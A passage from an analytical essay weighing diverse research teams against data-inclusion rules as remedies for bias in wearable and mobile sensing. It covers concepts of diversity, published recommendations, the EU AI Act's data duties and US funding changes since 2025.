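Belonging to a group may not be enough either. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that marginalised people can understand some institutions better than those who benefit from them. Its defenders think this should be checked case by case, and say the understanding comes from engaging with the issues, which belonging to the group makes more likely but does not guarantee. On this view, the number of women on a team is a poor measure of what the team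 knows about women's problems with a device.

### What counts as a diverse team

Supporters of diversity also mean different things by the word, often without noticing. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish three concepts of diversity. The egalitarian concept concerns whether the groups in a team are equally large, the representative concept whether the team matches some wider population, and the normic concept how far the team departs from the group that has traditionally dominated.

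The table applies all three to teams of 20, using proportions from the paper. Group A, which is dominant, makes up 40 percent of the wider population, and groups B, C and D make up 20 percent each. Group D has historically been excluded. The balance score is the chance that two random draws from the team come from different groups.

| Team (A, B, C, D) | Balance score | Members to replace to match the population | Members from outside group A |
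|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| 12, 4, 4, 0 | 0.56 | 4 | 40% |
| 0, 4, 4, 12 | 0.56 | 8 | 100% |

The last two teams get the same balance score, though one has nobody from the excluded group and the other has nobody from the dominant group. Under the representative concept, the team with 12 members from group A is the more diverse of the two. The paper suggests the opposite, apparently by mistake. Under the normic concept, that team is the least diverse of all three.

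The same distinction applies to datasets. A sample that matches the population includes few people from small groups, so some researchers have described a trade-off between diversity and fairness. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reply that the trade-off exists only for representative diversity. A team that recruits equal numbers from each group avoids it, although its sample no longer matches the population.

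### Rules that would bind any team

Researchers who put data first can point out that few studies check for unfairness. Yfantidou and colleagues found that 27 of 668 papers across six outlets for mobile and wearable computing in 2022 compared groups. None of the 56 papers from the MobiCom conference did. Of the 89 papers in their main review, all of which compared groups, three-quarters reported no attempt to reduce the gaps.

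They propose fourteen recommendations covering every stage of a project. Teams should recruit enough people from different groups, publish participants' protected attributes and check whether data is missing mainly from one group. After release, they should monitor the system and publish its performance with each new version. The researchers also suggest that their field require a data statement in which authors report their participants' sensitive attributes.

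Zhang and colleagues' framework starts earlier, by asking who will use a system and whom its results will affect. The team building it then chooses data, algorithms and a fairness measure to suit those people, justifies the measure, and discusses the results with them. As an example of good data collection, Zhang and colleagues cite GLOBEM, a dataset of phone and wearable recordings. Its researchers, some of whom also worked on the framework, recruited extra participants from groups defined by gender, race and immigration status.

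A rule would take effect faster than hiring. It would apply to an all-male laboratory next month, while a new generation of researchers takes decades to reach senior posts. A journal can enforce it by rejecting papers. It also targets the biased sample, the cause that mattered most in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment.

However, a form records only the characteristics its designers thought of. Yfantidou and colleagues describe a speech system whose signal was worse for people with dreadlocks because their hair blocked a gap the sound had to pass through. They also describe a radar sensor for head gestures that long hair disrupted. A data statement listing age, gender and race would have explained neither problem, just as a count by gender could not reveal the effect of handedness in the German housework study.

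The recommendations partly answer this objection, since they include considering physical characteristics beyond those the law protects, and consulting experts or running a small study first. A pilot with varied volunteers would reveal the hair problem even if nobody on the team had expected it. But somebody has to decide how varied the volunteers should be. Yfantidou and colleagues also recommend diverse annotators, so they seem to accept that it matters who does the research.

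Neither set of proposals has been tested as a whole. Zhang and colleagues say theirs still needs case studies and interviews with the people concerned. One of the fourteen recommendations, to generate synthetic data for missing groups, deserves particular caution, and its proposers call the technology experimental. A generator trained on data from two older adults cannot reliably reproduce the variety in how older adults walk.

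### Authority over the project

People can notice a problem but be unable to act on it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that adding people from marginalised groups to a team without support, and then expecting better results, may amount to "setting up these individuals for failure". They cite a study by Hofstra and colleagues of three decades of American doctoral dissertations. Students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce innovative work, but other researchers took less notice of it and it was less likely to lead to an academic post. Research on teams in general also suggests that gender diversity helps more when power is shared more equally.

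Kuhlman and colleagues list tokenism among the obstacles to diversity, and argue that if the field had more members from each group, no one member would have to speak for the rest. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) extend the criticism to how developers involve outsiders. They warn of "participation-washing", in which developers consult a community to make a project look legitimate, and argue that developers should recognise people's contributions as work.

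Many important decisions in sensing are hard to reverse. Suppose a junior researcher with dark skin joins a smartwatch project after the company has bought 100,000 optical sensors. She may be the first to notice that the watch loses her pulse, but she cannot change the hardware. If colleagues then ask her to write the fairness section of every paper, she becomes responsible for a problem she has no authority to fix.

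A sceptic could reply that if authority is what counts, the background of the person who has it should not matter. A regulator can refuse to clear a device that fails on dark skin, whatever the backgrounds of the regulator's staff. People without formal power sometimes change projects too, as the deaf colleague apparently did on the Brazilian company's sign-language project.

That case may be unusual, because the project depended on a signer's knowledge. The regulator is the stronger counterexample, although its staff also have to recognise a problem before they can act, which can take a long time, as it did with pulse oximeters. The evidence on shared power comes from outside machine learning. No experiment appears to have let the same kind of team member veto decisions in some projects and only give opinions in others.

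### Diversity as a matter of justice

The arguments so far treat diversity as a means to better systems, which Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think is too narrow. They criticise the "business case", the idea that an institution should value diversity only as far as it improves performance. In their view, this treats a team without diversity as normal. It also makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence by being useful, which existing members don't have to do.

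If access to research is a matter of fairness, a finding that programs written by women are as biased as those written by men is no reason to hire fewer women. Fairness can also be a reason to include the people a system affects. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that in public discussions about software that predicts reoffending, justice can require giving Black, Latinx and Indigenous people more than their proportional share of seats, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. The closest equivalent in sensing might be a care home that consults its residents, not only managers and families, before installing fall monitors.

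The demands of justice can conflict. Suppose a laboratory can afford either a post for a researcher from an underrepresented group or a study of 50 older adults. The post would be fairer to researchers and the study fairer to users, so appealing to justice does not settle which to fund. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga admit they have no general solution. They suggest discussing actions before values, since people with different reasons can often agree on what to do. They also suggest taking a longer view, because diversity is most likely to bring benefits in places that already value it for other reasons. This advice works well for cheap measures, such as advertising posts and studies more widely, but helps less when the budget covers only one project.

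The argument from justice also gives no reason to expect a fairer product. A university that hires on these grounds still has to test its step counters.

### What each remedy can change

| Remedy | Proposed by | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, partnerships and mentoring | Kuhlman and colleagues | Who does research and which questions they ask | Slow, and new staff may lack authority |
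| Recruitment of varied participants | Yfantidou and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | What models learn and which gaps tests can detect | The team has to know which differences matter |
| Data statements | Yfantidou and colleagues | What outsiders can check | Adds no participants |
| Participatory design | Zhang and colleagues; Kuhlman and colleagues | The purpose of a system and how to judge it | Developers can ignore the advice |
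| Legal duties | European Union | Products that companies sell | Exempts research and covers only some uses |

The evidence for the hiring remedies mostly concerns who enters a profession. Kuhlman and colleagues recommend partnerships with institutions that serve minority students. Historically Black colleges are 3 percent of American higher-education institutions but award 24 percent of the bachelor's degrees that Black Americans earn. They also note that in 2018 women made up 65.7 percent of law students at Howard University but no more than 49.6 percent at any of the five top-ranked law schools. These figures show where computing departments could find more students, but not whether a change in who studies law has changed the law, or whether a similar change in computing would alter software.

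American medicine has the longest record with inclusion rules. A 1993 law on research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers both women and minorities. Geller and colleagues (2018) examined federally funded trials published in 2015. In trials that enrolled both sexes, the median share of women was 46 percent, but only 26 percent of these trials reported any outcome by sex or adjusted for it. About 13 percent of all the trials analysed or reported results by race or ethnicity. Neither inclusion nor analysis had changed significantly since the team's earlier studies of trials published in 2004 and 2009. Without figures from before 1993, the study cannot show how much the law raised women's enrolment, but it does show that most trials enrolling both sexes still did not report whether results differed by sex two decades later.

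Reporting can also improve without a clear change in the samples, as it did for skin tone in validation studies of optical sensors. A journal that wants both balanced samples and subgroup results should probably require both, because neither seems to guarantee the other.

### The duty on representative data in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty on what datasets contain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the law with the changes that took effect in July 2026. Under Article 10, training and test data for systems the Act classes as high-risk must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them.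 Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

The Act sets no minimum numbers. Its phrase "sufficiently representative" sounds like Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's concept of representative diversity, which can leave too few people from small groups to test how well a system works for them. The separate duty to look for bias may require extra recruitment in such cases, depending on how regulators and standards bodies interpret it.

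None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include biometrics, employment and education according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

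The duties will apply to only some sensing systems. Emotion recognition is on the list of high-risk uses, and software that detects atrial fibrillation will usually count as a medical device. An ordinary step counter falls into neither category. For medical devices, the European Commission may also limit some of the duties where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would not require a typical IMWUT paper to describe its participants. A company that trained a high-risk product on the paper's dataset would have to meet the standard itself.

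To check for bias, a company may need to know people's ethnicity or health, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a allows companies to use such data for this purpose when no other data will do, if they keep it secure, do not share it and delete it afterwards. The European Union extended this permission to systems that are not high-risk, but stated that it does not oblige companies to test them. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such data still be used only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data.

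These conditions fit poorly with open science. If a company deletes its ethnicity records after correcting a bias, it protects participants but prevents outside auditors from repeating the test. Publishing totals for each group, as in a data statement, avoids most of the privacy risk but does not let anyone else calculate the gap between groups.

The EU AI Act treats the make-up of teams very differently from data. Article 95 mentions diverse development teams only as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. European lawmakers have in effect sided with those who would regulate the data first.

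### American funding rules since 2025

The US government has acted against programmes that aim to diversify research teams. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. A second order required grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, announced that efforts to broaden participation in science must be open to all Americans, and began cancelling awards that did not fit its new priorities. In August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the National Institutes of Health to keep cancelling similar grants while lawsuits continued.

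These measures threaten funding for several remedies that Kuhlman and colleagues favour, such as travel grants reserved for students from underrepresented groups. Mentoring open to everyone and partnerships with historically Black colleges, which admit students of any race, are easier to defend.

The rules on participants are more durable because Congress wrote them into law. An executive order cannot repeal the 1993 inclusion requirement. A 2022 law also requires companies to submit diversity plans for late-stage drug trials and some studies of medical devices, but only once the FDA has issued final guidance. The FDA removed its draft guidance from its website in January 2025, restored it after a court order, and missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version. Most sensing research is not clinical research, so these laws have little effect on who is included in, for example, a dataset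 of people walking and sitting.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute would shrink if researchers knew how often people from an affected group spot a failure that a good checklist and a varied pilot study would miss. Those who favour diverse teams expect this to be common, and the example of dreadlocks shows why. Those who favour data rules can answer that a pilot with varied volunteers would have caught that problem. The two sides also disagree about how teams respond to rules. If most researchers fill in the form and change nothing else, their attitudes matter more.

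Those who emphasise power ask whether the same people produce fairer systems when they can delay a release or change the recruitment plan than when they can only advise. Hiring or consultation alone might be enough if this authority makes no difference. If it makes a large difference, studies that only count the women or minority members on a team will keep finding weak effects, even if diversity can help.

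The argument from justice for diverse teams does not depend on how diversity affects the systems they build, but the cost of acting on it does. In exercise science, teams with more women also tend to study more women. If hiring women led sensing laboratories to recruit more women as participants, the money spent on hiring could also benefit users. If the association mostly reflects the topics that teams choose to study, a laboratory would have to pay for a diverse team and a diverse sample separately.
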